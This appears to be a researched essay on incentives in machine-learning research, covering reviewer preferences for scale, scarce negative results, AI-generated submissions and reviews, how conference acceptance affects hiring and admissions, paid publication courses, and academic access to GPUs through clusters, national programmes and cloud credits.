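In the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes a "complexity premium" in which reviewers take large models and elaborate training as signs of serious work, so small experiments that isolate one mechanism seem insubstantial. Groups with little compute suffer most, because they may have a good idea but be unable to afford the large experiment that would get it through review.

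Diaz-Rodriguez's alternative, which he calls Ideas First, has three steps. The researcher states an idea about how a model works, derives a visible pattern, or "signature", that should appear if the idea is right, and designs an experiment to look for it. One of his examples is mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples, such as two photographs, together with their labels. The idea is that this makes a model behave smoothly between examples. If so, the model's scores should change in roughly a straight line as one photograph gives way to the other. A researcher can check for that line without beating existing benchmark results. Diaz-Rodriguez still wants large benchmarks where they help test an idea, but he asks reviewers not to demand large experiments for a mainly conceptual contribution.

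Like Lipton and Steinhardt, he argues from experience and examples. The direct evidence on whether reviewers favour compute is weak. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* compared accepted ICLR papers from 2022 to 2024 with 613 rejected or withdrawn submissions. The accepted papers used more GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar.

A few very large projects can dominate the average number of GPUs, which makes it a poor guide. Across all the accepted papers in the study, the mean was 46 GPUs and the median was four. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. If rejected papers gave the number no more often, the comparison between accepted and rejected papers rests on roughly 100 rejected ones. The team's introduction links GPU access to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences it covered, but only ICLR published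 its rejections, so the claim has no real support for the other seven. The team also cites an earlier analysis of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022, in which review scores mainly tracked perceived novelty and clarity.

In a larger study of what happens after acceptance, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They measured each paper's computing capability by the number of GPUs used and the top speed of each. From 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of the papers with usable GPU data had 84% to 90% of the computing capability but received 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards.

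Papers that used ten times as much hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, after adjusting for factors such as topic and year. The difference may come from scale itself or from the fame of the institutions that can afford it. The award figures are more relevant to the complaint because conference committees choose the winners. A fifth of the papers won 20% to 33% of the awards, which suggests at most a mild preference for scale. But every paper in the study had already passed review, so Chen and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers had rejected good small experiments.

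Neither study supports the idea that reviewers mainly reward a big GPU budget. Both could still have missed a serious problem, because a student who expects reviewers to demand a model 70 times larger may never write the paper, and it then won't appear among the rejections. In the ideal test, reviewers would judge two versions of the same paper that differ only in the scale of the experiments.

### Why authors rarely submit negative results

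Diaz-Rodriguez says that the field underreports negative results (sound evidence that an idea doesn't help) because it judges papers by gains on benchmarks. He gives no figures, and abandoned experiments are hard to count.

Negative results do badly on both of the questions that ICLR asks its reviewers. One difficulty is that they need more evidence. If the student comparing two reading orders finds that the easy-first model is clearly better, one careful comparison shows that the method can work. If there is no difference, a reviewer can reasonably ask whether another ordering or training step size would have helped. To answer, the student might have to test three orderings and a shuffled baseline, each at three step sizes, with three repeats of each combination. That means training 36 models instead of two, which raises the cost from about $330 to about $6,000, and the reviewer could still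 ask about larger models.

The other difficulty is showing that a negative result is significant. Most new ideas fail, so one more failure is rarely surprising. A negative result matters more when it contradicts something many researchers believe. Lipton and Steinhardt cited one such result as valuable, the finding that tuning explained years of supposed progress in model design. When a student's own untried idea fails, the result usually doesn't contradict a well-known claim.

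Students can anticipate all this, so they tend to move on when an experiment fails. The GPU study provides weak evidence of this. It had both published and self-reported GPU numbers for 140 papers, and 46% of the first authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Their comments suggested that some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments they left out, which could have been failures or routine preliminary runs.

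Reviewers may therefore be less hostile to negative results than authors think. Authors submit few of them, which limits how many a conference can accept. To find out how reviewers would respond, an author would have to spend months writing up a negative result while the deadline for a safer paper approached.

### Papers written with AI

AI systems have made papers much easier to produce but not much easier to check properly. Raffel reports that a coding agent, given a few starting papers and an outline of the research process, can produce a plausible workshop submission in a few hours on a machine with several GPUs. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with a lower bar for acceptance. Reputable conferences have accepted papers produced by more elaborate systems.

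Volunteers have to work out whether anyone has checked a submission's contents. At ICLR 2026, many submissions cited papers that did not exist, a typical error of language models. The organisers wrote software to look up every reference, but it raised many false alarms, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain invented references. These were some of the 779 papers that ICLR rejected for breaking its rules.

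NeurIPS had a similar problem in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for light editing. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes running the submissions through a commercial detector, which splits a text into passages of about 300 words and estimates whether AI wrote each one. The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, and asked for proof of the authors' own work on another 123.

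In samples from the track for datasets and evaluations, where papers look more like ordinary research, the share of papers with at least half their passages flagged as AI-written rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. The detector judges wording, and many researchers use AI to improve their English, so these papers may contain good experiments that a human designed and ran. But a polished paper used to be at least weak evidence that someone had spent months on it, and reviewers can no longer rely on that.

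If ICLR 2027 received 60,000 submissions, it would need 240,000 reviews at four per paper. The 2026 reviewers wrote about four each and would have to write 13. The pool will have grown, since most papers have an author who must review. But about 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and the chairs expected that share to be much higher for 2027. In Liu and colleagues' model, a heavier load pushes reviewers towards shortcuts. Some reviewers already hand the job to AI. ICLR ran two detectors over its 2026 reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both flagged as entirely machine-written.

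AI can also help before a paper reaches reviewers. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives authors private comments on a draft. At ICML, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said the comments had led them to run new experiments. Among those with theoretical results, 35% said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, and Google staff helped write the announcement. Still, if the tool finds a missing experiment before submission and the author can afford to run it, a reviewer doesn't have to point it out.

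### What review still catches

The case for conference review is that readers need some way to choose among 20,000 papers. ICLR's chairs add that the prospect of review makes authors more thorough, and that acceptance helps outsiders and hiring committees who can't judge the work themselves. They acknowledge that the true impact of research often takes years to become visible, and regard publication as an intermediate signal.

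There is decent evidence that reviewers can recognise weak papers. Of the ICLR 2026 submissions with no author on the reviewing committee, the organisers rejected a quarter without review. Reviewers and area chairs accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had a committee member among their authors. Review is double-blind, so reviewers should not have known which papers these were and were presumably responding to the papers themselves. They may have been reacting partly to unfamiliar style, though, and the chairs stress that many papers without a committee author were excellent and got in.

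The NeurIPS chairs believe they upheld their standards in 2025, noting that the acceptance rate was similar to earlier years' and that decisions mostly followed reviewers' scores. The steady acceptance rate offers only limited support, because the same rate can go with better or worse papers, as in Liu and colleagues' model. Raffel describes acceptance as historically a "noisy but somewhat meaningful" sign of future impact, and worries that the growing volume of papers could obscure that signal.

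Cortes and Lawrence checked the citations of the 2014 NeurIPS submissions seven years later. Among rejected papers that were later published elsewhere, those with higher review scores had received more citations, but among accepted papers, scores and citations were unrelated. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting the best ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and the study covered only one conference, which was much smaller then. But if the same holds today, a student has good reason to make a paper solid enough to be accepted, and much less reason to expect reviewers to recognise a more important idea.

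## What admissions and hiring reward

The randomness in conference review matters more because employers and admissions committees appear to give the decisions a lot of weight. The best evidence is that students whose first paper is accepted are more likely to reach a top company than similar students whose paper received similar scores but was rejected.

### What one acceptance is worth to an employer

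In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, the economists Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed the careers of about 150,000 people who published at any of 89 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023. They matched each person to the education and job history on that person's LinkedIn profile.

Companies hired a growing share of new researchers. Among people who finished a doctorate in 2005, 26% held a tenure-track job three years later, and 5% worked for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. For those who finished in 2020, the shares were 15% and 11%.

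Each AI conference paper that a student published before finishing a doctorate was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of starting at one of these top firms, a 9% increase relative to the average chance. Students who already want to work at Google may be more eager to publish in AI, so this doesn't prove that the papers got anyone hired.

ICLR allows a better test because it publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews. Miserocchi and colleagues took about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and compared those whose paper got in with those whose paper didn't. A simple comparison would be unfair, since the accepted authors had higher scores and stronger records to begin with. The economists therefore set aside anyone already at a top firm and gave each rejected author a weight of

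p / (1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance of acceptance for someone with that record and those scores. A rejected author with a 60% chance counts as 1.5 people, and one with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person. The economists chose the estimates so that the two groups matched on average in their most common and lowest review scores, number of co-authors, age, gender, education, earlier papers and earlier jobs. The effect of acceptance is the change in the accepted authors' employment after the conference, minus the change among the weighted rejected authors.

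Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points one year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The economists summarise the effect as 2 to 6 points. Before weighting, the rate among accepted authors was 2.4 points higher than the rate of about 4.4% among rejected authors. Most accepted authors therefore did not move to a top firm, but one accepted paper raised their chances by half or more.

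Students and postdocs gained the most. For them, the effect grew from 1.8 points in the year of the conference to 9.4 points three years later, while for people in other academic jobs it stayed around 2 points.

Part of the benefit may come from attending the conference, where sponsors pay between $5,000 and $100,000 and often hold recruiting events. Acceptance made students and postdocs about 1 percentage point more likely to work for one of that year's smaller sponsors within a year. It had no such effect for companies that sponsored only the previous or following conference, so meeting recruiters in person probably helps a little. The six top firms sponsor ICLR almost every year, so it is hard to tell how much of their hiring comes from meeting candidates there.

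The benefit also took a different form for men and women.

| Students and postdocs | Effect of acceptance on working at a top firm | Effect on holding a tenure-track job |
|---|---|---|
| 2,354 men | +1.8 points in the same year, +9.4 after three years | No increase |
| 728 women | +2.8 points in the same year, no lasting increase | +4 points in the same year, +7 after one to two years |

Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities were trying to hire more women, but they did not test this explanation. The estimates for women at top firms are imprecise because the group is small.

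These results assume that accepted and rejected authors who looked alike would have had similar careers given the same decision. Even after weighting, the accepted papers had an average review score 0.38 points higher, and an area chair may have noticed strengths that the scores missed. The job data also stop in 2023, and the list of top firms omits OpenAI and Anthropic. The economists plan to revise the list and present the paper as work in progress.

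Still, the study gives students a clear reason to choose work that will pass review before they look for a job. Acceptance itself seems to help, even though employers can read a rejected ICLR paper as easily as an accepted one. A two-year project that reaches a conference after graduation comes too late to help. The study doesn't show whether an unusually important paper helps more than an ordinary one, so it doesn't establish how much an ambitious student gives up.

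Some anecdotal evidence suggests that companies value publication as a credential more than they value the contents of the papers. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more", 2026) reports one researcher's complaint that conference papers contain too much exaggeration and fabrication. The article adds that leading laboratories still rely on such papers when hiring. One researcher's remark is poor evidence of how a whole industry hires, although it fits the ICLR results.

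The same article describes an attempt by SAI, a group co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, to check the 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for talks. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and only eight confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims. Many failed because of missing files, broken software or models that were no longer online, so the original results may still be correct. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900. Few employers would spend that much to check an applicant's paper, so a student gets little career benefit from the extra months it takes to make a result easy to reproduce.

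### Fewer papers after the move

Researchers publish much less after they join a top firm. Miserocchi and colleagues compared them with researchers who moved into tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, those at top firms were publishing 57% fewer papers a year relative to the academics. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers.

The economists estimate that without these moves, about 1,050 more AI papers and 1,978 more papers in other areas of computer science would be published each year. They caution that this estimate is too high if people publish unusually fast just before a move to attract an offer, and too low if their output would have kept growing at a university.

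Not all of the lost papers were important. Researchers at top firms became about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cited within three years, but more likely to publish an AI paper among the most cited 10%. Their influential work in other areas of computer science declined. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that companies neglect topics such as fairness, or theory with no early commercial use, but they have not yet tested this.

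Papers help a student who hopes to work at a company mainly until the job offer, so the student has little reason to begin work that would take ten years at a university to produce results. Researchers who went to top firms were already publishing faster before they moved than those who took tenure-track jobs, especially in AI. This may be because firms pick the most productive people, or because people who want such jobs publish more.

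### Getting into a doctoral programme

Students now worry about papers before they begin a doctorate. The evidence on admissions comes mostly from official advice and personal accounts, and is much weaker than that on company hiring.

Official admissions requirements contain little about papers. Stanford's *PhD Admissions* page asks computer science applicants to list all their publications but sets no minimum. It says that successful applicants typically have grades of at least 3.6 out of 4, and that the department doesn't consider scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. Dropping the test removes one way to compare students from different universities, which could make a conference paper count for more.

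A Brown University faculty member who has read thousands of applications wrote Parenthetically Speaking's guide *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* in 2021 and 2022. The guide explains that funding a doctoral student for five years costs roughly $300,000, so professors prefer applicants who already have some research skills. A paper at a serious conference "definitely helps", but most undergraduates won't have a meaningful one. Professors will also want to know whether the applicant led the thinking or just wrote some scripts. Students without a paper can show their ability in other ways, such as by reimplementing a published algorithm and measuring how well it works.

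Machine learning is harder to get into than most of computer science. The Brown professor writes that so many people apply in AI that faculty there are as selective as faculty at a university one tier higher. A paper that would make an applicant stand out in another area may be fairly ordinary in machine learning.

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, wrote an admissions guide after Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and three other universities offered him places. Dettmers (2018) ranks recommendation letters first and research experience second. Committees judge that experience by the number of papers, whether the applicant was first author, and the prestige of the conference. He also estimates the chances of admission to one unnamed top programme.

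| Undergraduate university | Papers | Strong letters | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 1 to 3 | At least 1 | 38% |
| Top 4 | 1 to 3 | At least 1 | 14% |
| Top 20 | 2 to 4 | At least 1 | 21% |
| Below the top 20, but the best in its country | 2 to 4 | At least 1 | 11% |
| Below the top 20, and not the best in its country | More than 4 | At least 2 | 5% |

All of these applicants also have a personal connection to the programme. Dettmers had statistics on universities and papers, but his information on letters and connections came from conversations with admitted students. The table has no row for people without papers, so it doesn't show how much a paper adds. It does suggest that the university's name matters a great deal, since an applicant from an obscure university with five papers had a much lower chance of admission than one from a top-two university with a single paper.

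Dettmers also explains why a professor might care about the conference's name. A student who has already published at NeurIPS can probably aim for it again next year, while one who has published only at a lesser conference may need another year of training. Unusual creativity helps an applicant much less, because a committee can't tell a creative researcher from a lucky one after a single paper. Citations accumulate too slowly to help the committee decide. These criteria are sensible for judging applicants the committee doesn't know, but they give undergraduates little reason to try exploratory research.

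Dettmers was already complaining in 2018 of "publication inflation", in which a single paper loses value as more applicants meet the same standard. In *How to Choose Your Grad School* (2022), he writes that even undergraduates need to optimise their paper count, and that many new doctoral students in machine learning can already generate and test ideas almost independently.

The timing of applications adds to the pressure. American doctoral programmes mostly take applications in December, during the last year of a four-year degree. For someone applying this December, the last main conference to announce decisions was NeurIPS, in September. Its papers were due in early May, so the student had to finish the work by the end of their third year, while taking classes. They could have sent a later project to ICLR, but its decisions come too late for many applications.

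An undergraduate in this position benefits from joining a doctoral student's project that is already making progress. Dettmers estimates that people credit a second author with a quarter to a half of the work and discount anyone listed third or later, but even being third author shows that the student has been through the whole process. This favours projects with parts that a newcomer can finish in a few months, such as running an existing method on one more benchmark. The experiment on reading order would be a riskier choice.

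Recommendation letters can reduce the risk of working on an idea that might fail, because a professor can describe how carefully the student tested it. Both guides treat letters as very important. The *Computer Science Graduate School Application Guide* also includes applications from students who got into programmes of varying selectivity without having published undergraduate research. These examples show that papers aren't always necessary, but not how often applicants without them succeed.

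### Paying for a first paper

Some students now pay for help with a first paper. Algoverse, an online company, tells university and school students that they can publish their own research at top AI conferences. Its 12-week course cost $3,325. The company drew press attention in December 2025 because of its founder, Kevin Zhu, who had recently finished a bachelor's degree at Berkeley. Landymore reported in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* that Zhu claimed 113 papers that year, 89 of them at NeurIPS, and that many of the co-authors were Algoverse students.

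Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, said that nobody could have contributed meaningfully to so many papers, and suspected that AI tools had done much of the work. General (2026), in *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers*, adds that the topics included finding nomadic herders in Africa, assessing skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects, which would normally require different kinds of expertise. Zhu told the Guardian that his teams used standard tools, and sometimes language models for copy-editing or clarity. Neither Landymore nor General reports that anyone had checked the experiments, so the dispute is mainly about whether the number of papers is plausible.

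Algoverse (2025) announced 60 papers by 230 students, up from seven papers the year before, and grouped them under what appear to be the names of workshops, which have a lower bar than the main track. Many readers would take 89 papers at NeurIPS to mean main-track papers, and the announcement, which calls NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in the field, doesn't explain the difference. Several papers appear under two headings, so the figure of 89 may include repeats.

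Zhu replied to the criticism in an online discussion. He compared the fee to tuition for a master's degree and said that it pays for mentoring, advice and compute. He argued that many students have no realistic way into a university laboratory, and said that in his experience the few undergraduate places at Berkeley went disproportionately to people from wealthy backgrounds. He pointed to the company's financial aid and a separate free fellowship on AI safety. He also said that his papers were a "rounding error" in the growth of submissions, that they had met the same standard as everyone else's, and that he would welcome a higher one.

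His point about access is serious. Dettmers estimates that people at famous universities with personal connections have the best odds, and he spent an extra year on his master's degree to fit in research internships. But a $3,325 course also excludes many students, even with some financial aid. University courses that let whole classes do research can also widen access.

One company's sixty papers could take up a noticeable share of a workshop's reviewers' time, though they are few compared with all submissions to NeurIPS 2025.

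It is unclear how much such papers help students. Algoverse says the previous year's authors went on to Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, but it gives no figures for applicants without a paper or for its own students whom universities rejected. A careful professor would ask what each of the roughly four students per paper had done. A 12-week course that aims to end with a submission has to choose questions that beginners can answer in that time. Tests of existing models suit it well, and many of the papers on the company's list are such tests.

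### Faculty jobs and department rankings

The effect of papers on faculty hiring is harder to establish, because successful authors often choose to work elsewhere. In Miserocchi and colleagues' data, people who went straight into tenure-track jobs averaged 0.5 AI papers and 1.1 other computer science papers before graduating, while those who went to top firms averaged 1.1 and 1.5. These averages cover two decades and every area of computer science, so they are surely far below what a machine-learning department expects today.

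In one study, an extra paper outside AI slightly raised the chance of starting in a tenure-track job, while an extra AI paper made no difference. The study recorded only the jobs people took, not the offers they refused or the applications that failed. People with AI papers also receive offers from companies that pay much better, and many accept, so the result doesn't show that hiring committees ignore AI papers.

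Rankings give departments another reason to care about paper counts. CSRankings, a website that the computer scientist Emery Berger started, ranks computer science departments by their professors' papers at selected conferences. Its operators chose the conferences in consultation with faculty at a range of institutions. The site divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a professor who publishes with three students earns the department a quarter of a point, regardless of the paper's influence. If the four split the work into two accepted papers, the department would earn half a point.

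Dividing the credit discourages adding an author who did nothing, since that lowers everyone else's share. A count of papers at respected conferences is also harder to distort than a survey of reputations, and it lets a lesser-known department show what it produces. Because the site leaves out journals and most smaller meetings, a professor can't raise the department's ranking by publishing in places with low standards.

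A department that wanted to rise in the ranking would prefer a candidate who publishes five papers a year to one who publishes a single, better paper. There is only anecdotal evidence of how often committees think this way. Student applicants use rankings, though the Brown professor tells them to read papers and find people whose work interests them instead. If enough students choose by rank, even a department that dislikes the ranking has a reason to care about it.

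Professors without tenure also have reason to choose projects that fit together. Dettmers observes that new professors often feel they must stay close to one research direction until they get tenure, while tenured professors can take up something new with a student. This is one person's impression, but it matches the usual demand for a coherent research programme. A new professor would do well to pick a question that divides into several related papers, each of which can be published even if the next one fails. A single large experiment with an uncertain result fits this plan badly.

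### Authors with dozens of papers a year

A professor, like the field as a whole, can spread the risk of failure across many projects. Suppose a professor supervises 15 doctoral students who each publish three papers a year. The professor could properly be an author on all 45, but would have less than 43 hours for each, even working 40 hours a week for 48 weeks on nothing else. If three students' projects fail, the professor still has 36 papers, but those students may have none. Large groups therefore tend to suit projects that run in parallel and need little of the professor's time.

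A long list of papers may reflect good management, light supervision or barely earned authorship, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. Zhu's 113 papers come to more than two a week. Farid said he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers in a year, let alone help write them. Proposed caps on the number of papers a hiring committee reads would at least make such a total less useful.

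The largest preprint server, arXiv, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month in October 2026. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that the decision has intensified the debate about how to protect the scientific literature as AI increases the volume of poor work. The limit still allows 24 papers a year, and it might barely affect a professor whose students upload their own papers. A student with no group to share the uploading would reach the limit sooner, but few students have more than 24 papers a year to post.

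## What computing and staff academics can pay for

A professor with 15 doctoral students has to pay them and find GPUs for their experiments. Each student costs roughly $300,000 over five years, according to the Brown University guide, or about $60,000 a year. That $60,000 would rent 30,000 GPU-hours at two dollars each, enough to keep three or four GPUs running all year. Professors can rarely use student funding for computing, or the reverse, because funders usually decide in advance what their money is for, and some give computing time instead of money.

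### Buying a machine or sharing one

Many groups buy their own GPUs on a grant. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, put the cost of a machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, at under $200,000. Reserving a similar machine from Amazon's cloud service for five years cost about $650,000. At two dollars per GPU-hour, $200,000 rents 100,000 GPU-hours, which the machine could deliver in about 17 months of constant use. A group that keeps its machine busy therefore saves a lot by owning it, but a group that only needs GPUs in the month before a deadline may not. An owner also has to arrange electricity, cooling and repairs.

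The scheduling software on computing clusters that university groups share usually stops any job that runs past a time limit. A student training a model for two weeks may have to save it every few days and queue again.

On Bede, a cluster shared by universities in the north of England, a student whose experiment fits on the older GPUs can start much sooner. According to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026), demand for Bede's newest GPUs exceeds supply, while its V100s, which are several generations older, have spare capacity. Bede lost its previous funding in July 2026, and six of its eight members agreed to pay for another year.

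In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked academics what computing they could use for a single project. They circulated the survey for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions replied. About 60% were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer GPUs.

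About 85% of respondents had no budget for renting cloud computers, and two-thirds rated their cluster 3 out of 5 or lower. One reported waiting two or three days for a GPU, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. For 41%, the cluster could not run one job across several machines, which in practice limits a job to about eight GPUs. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small, and people unhappy with their GPUs may have been more likely to reply.

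### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long academics would need to pretrain some well-known models. They timed a few training steps on each type of machine and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training. They did not train the models in full, so a real run would probably take somewhat longer. These are their estimates for Pythia, a family of open language models, with 2024 hardware prices.

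| Model size (parameters) | Four RTX 3090s (about $13,000) | Four A100s ($85,000) | Four H100s ($130,000) | Eight H100s ($250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 31 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 69 days | 32 days |

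The RTX 3090 is a consumer GPU. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, the newest data-centre GPU at the time.

A group with four A100s could train Pythia's one-billion-parameter model in under three weeks. The 2.8-billion-parameter model would take most of the 14 weeks between this year's ICML and NeurIPS deadlines on the same GPUs, so a comparison, which needs at least two models, would not fit between them. The hypothetical student testing the order of training text used much less text per model than Pythia's makers did. That student's two small models would take about four days on four A100s, which a typical group could manage.

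These times depend on someone knowing how to set up the training. With default settings, the one-billion-parameter model took 41 days instead of 18 on four A100s. Some of the improvements have no downside for the user, such as compiling the model into code written for the GPU. Others give up some speed to save memory, for example by splitting the model's data across the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each. Even so, the memory-saving methods often made training faster overall, because the freed memory let each GPU process more examples at once.

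Picking the right combination of memory-saving methods is hard. The best combination was 2.3 times as fast as the median, which was slower than using none of the methods. Khandelwal and colleagues wrote software that tries the combinations in a few hours. For the one-billion-parameter model, cutting training from 41 days to 18 saves about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400 at two dollars per GPU-hour. A student with the right skills can therefore make up for some missing hardware.

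*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* provides the best follow-up evidence, and its median of four GPUs per paper matches the 2024 survey's. The research team searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, found 5,889 about large pretrained models, and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, and this changed little over the period. Papers on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than the rest but made up only 13% of the total.

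The team's finding that about one paper in six stated its number of GPUs is probably a little low, because the language model used to extract the numbers missed some. In the 312 surveyed papers, the model found 116 GPU counts and human readers found 172. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, the true share would be nearer 25%. The papers' authors could supply a number for 288 of the 312, so conferences could presumably get this information by requiring it.

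### National machines

Governments also run large computers and give researchers time on them. In the United States, the main programme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR matches research teams with existing university supercomputers and with services that companies donate.

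Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list five federally supported clusters with a total of 1,360 H100-class GPUs, as well as many older GPUs. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources in its first two and a half years. Dividing all 1,360 GPUs evenly among the roughly 360 new teams each year would give each team the equivalent of about four GPUs running all year. However, other programmes also use some of these machines, and many teams need far less.

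The British equivalent, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), relies on a few very large machines. The biggest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GPUs of the same class, four times as many as the five American clusters combined. The United States has large public supercomputers outside NAIRR, so this isn't a comparison of the two countries' total computing.

Applicants to either programme have to write a proposal, wait for a decision and then use their computing time before it expires. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a notice from the British research funding agency UKRI, sets out the rules for the smaller British awards, and another UKRI notice covers a larger kind.

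| Award | Size | Wait | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up | A test on one machine | Review within 2 weeks | 3 months |
| NAIRR research | What the team can justify | Up to 3 months for a decision, then 1 to 3 weeks to get started | 12 months |
| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | About 1 month | 3 months |
| AIRR larger award | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | – | 6 months |

Because of the waits, a NAIRR team that wanted to start training in February, for a NeurIPS deadline in early May, might have to apply by mid-October. A NAIRR research proposal is limited to three pages but has to show how the team calculated the computing it needs, ideally from its own tests. Dahan and colleagues warn that proposals often fail to show that the team has experience at a similar scale. Asking for this evidence is a sensible check against waste, but it's hard on a group attempting its first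 large experiment. The start-up awards exist partly to let newcomers run the tests they need for a bigger request.

Small awards can be enough for a main-conference paper. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a Cornell team that used a start-up award to build a simulated environment in which AI models tie and untie knots. The team presented the work at NeurIPS.

A Gateway award is worth about $20,000 at the two-dollar rate. That is more than enough for the 36 small models (about 3,000 GPU-hours) that the invented student might need to make a negative result convincing. One UKRI or government official lightly reviews each application and sorts it into one of three tiers. If there isn't enough machine time for everyone, UKRI chooses partly at random and favours people in the top tier who haven't used the machines before. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada lets some existing award holders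 submit a short progress report instead of a full application, according to its *RAC application guide*.

NAIRR and AIRR also consider a project's topic. NAIRR gives priority to areas such as AI for scientific discovery, interpretability and security. Gateway applicants have to explain how their project supports the British government's industrial strategy or other policies. A student asking whether the order of training text matters could probably make a case under either set of rules, but a project on cancer or clean energy would fit more easily.

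Neither programme could easily provide the 816,000 GPU-hours for the large version of that experiment. The experiment would take all 1,360 of NAIRR's H100-class GPUs for 25 days, or the whole of Isambard-AI for about six. The largest British award in the table would cover less than a fifth of the GPU-hours. The computers are big enough, but either programme would have to turn away many smaller projects to make room.

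Academic users may soon face more competition for these machines. An official evaluation found that the AIRR had enough capacity for its users in its early phase, when 43 universities ran 414 projects on it. But *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that demand is already starting to strain capacity, partly because a government-backed fund also gives start-ups time on the machines. A survey of British users found that national machines supply just under a third of academic computing. The survey may overstate that share, because its recruitment method probably brought in many existing users of those machines.

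The British government has promised more than £1 billion to make the AIRR twenty times bigger by 2030. American plans are harder to add up. A government task force once proposed $2.6 billion for NAIRR over six years, but this year's announcements are much smaller. NSF is paying $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme, and GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that this money can't go directly to research or to buying hardware. NSF has also announced $100 million for regional computing hubs. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF’s Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that hardware costs and the number of researchers who rely on these facilities are growing faster than public investment.

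NSF has also funded one well-equipped team to build models for everyone. According to NSF, it contributed $75 million and the GPU maker Nvidia contributed $77 million to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI will train fully open models for science. Researchers could then study or fine-tune these models, but that wouldn't help the student with the two reading orders.

### Company credits and rented GPUs

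Cloud companies also give academics free credits. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, a commercial guide, lists up to $5,000 from Google for professors and postdocs and $1,000 for doctoral students. At two dollars per GPU-hour, $1,000 would pay for the student's pair of small models three times, but the largest cloud companies often charge more. Amazon's credits expire after a year.

Some donations are much bigger. Brooks (2025) reports that Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave NAIRR a million H100 hours, more than enough for the large reading-order experiment. But in January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the Amazon, Google and Nvidia cloud services as "on pause" for NAIRR. A professor can't safely plan a student's three-year project around computing that a company might stop donating.

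Researchers who rent GPUs with their own money avoid the application and usually the queue. Four GPUs cost about $1,300 for a week at $2 per GPU-hour. Renting works well for a final experiment before a deadline, if the group has the money. But researchers pay for every hour a rented machine is switched on, even if a program crashes on Friday night and nobody notices all weekend. On a university cluster, the same mistake wastes computing time, but the student probably doesn't pay for it.

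### What grants pay for

Most academic groups depend on government grants. Among the papers on large pretrained models that named their type of funder, about 85% had government money, 29% had company money and 10% had foundation money, with some having more than one type. Only a minority of papers in the collection named their type of funder, and researchers may be more careful to acknowledge a government agency that requires it than a company that lent a few GPUs.

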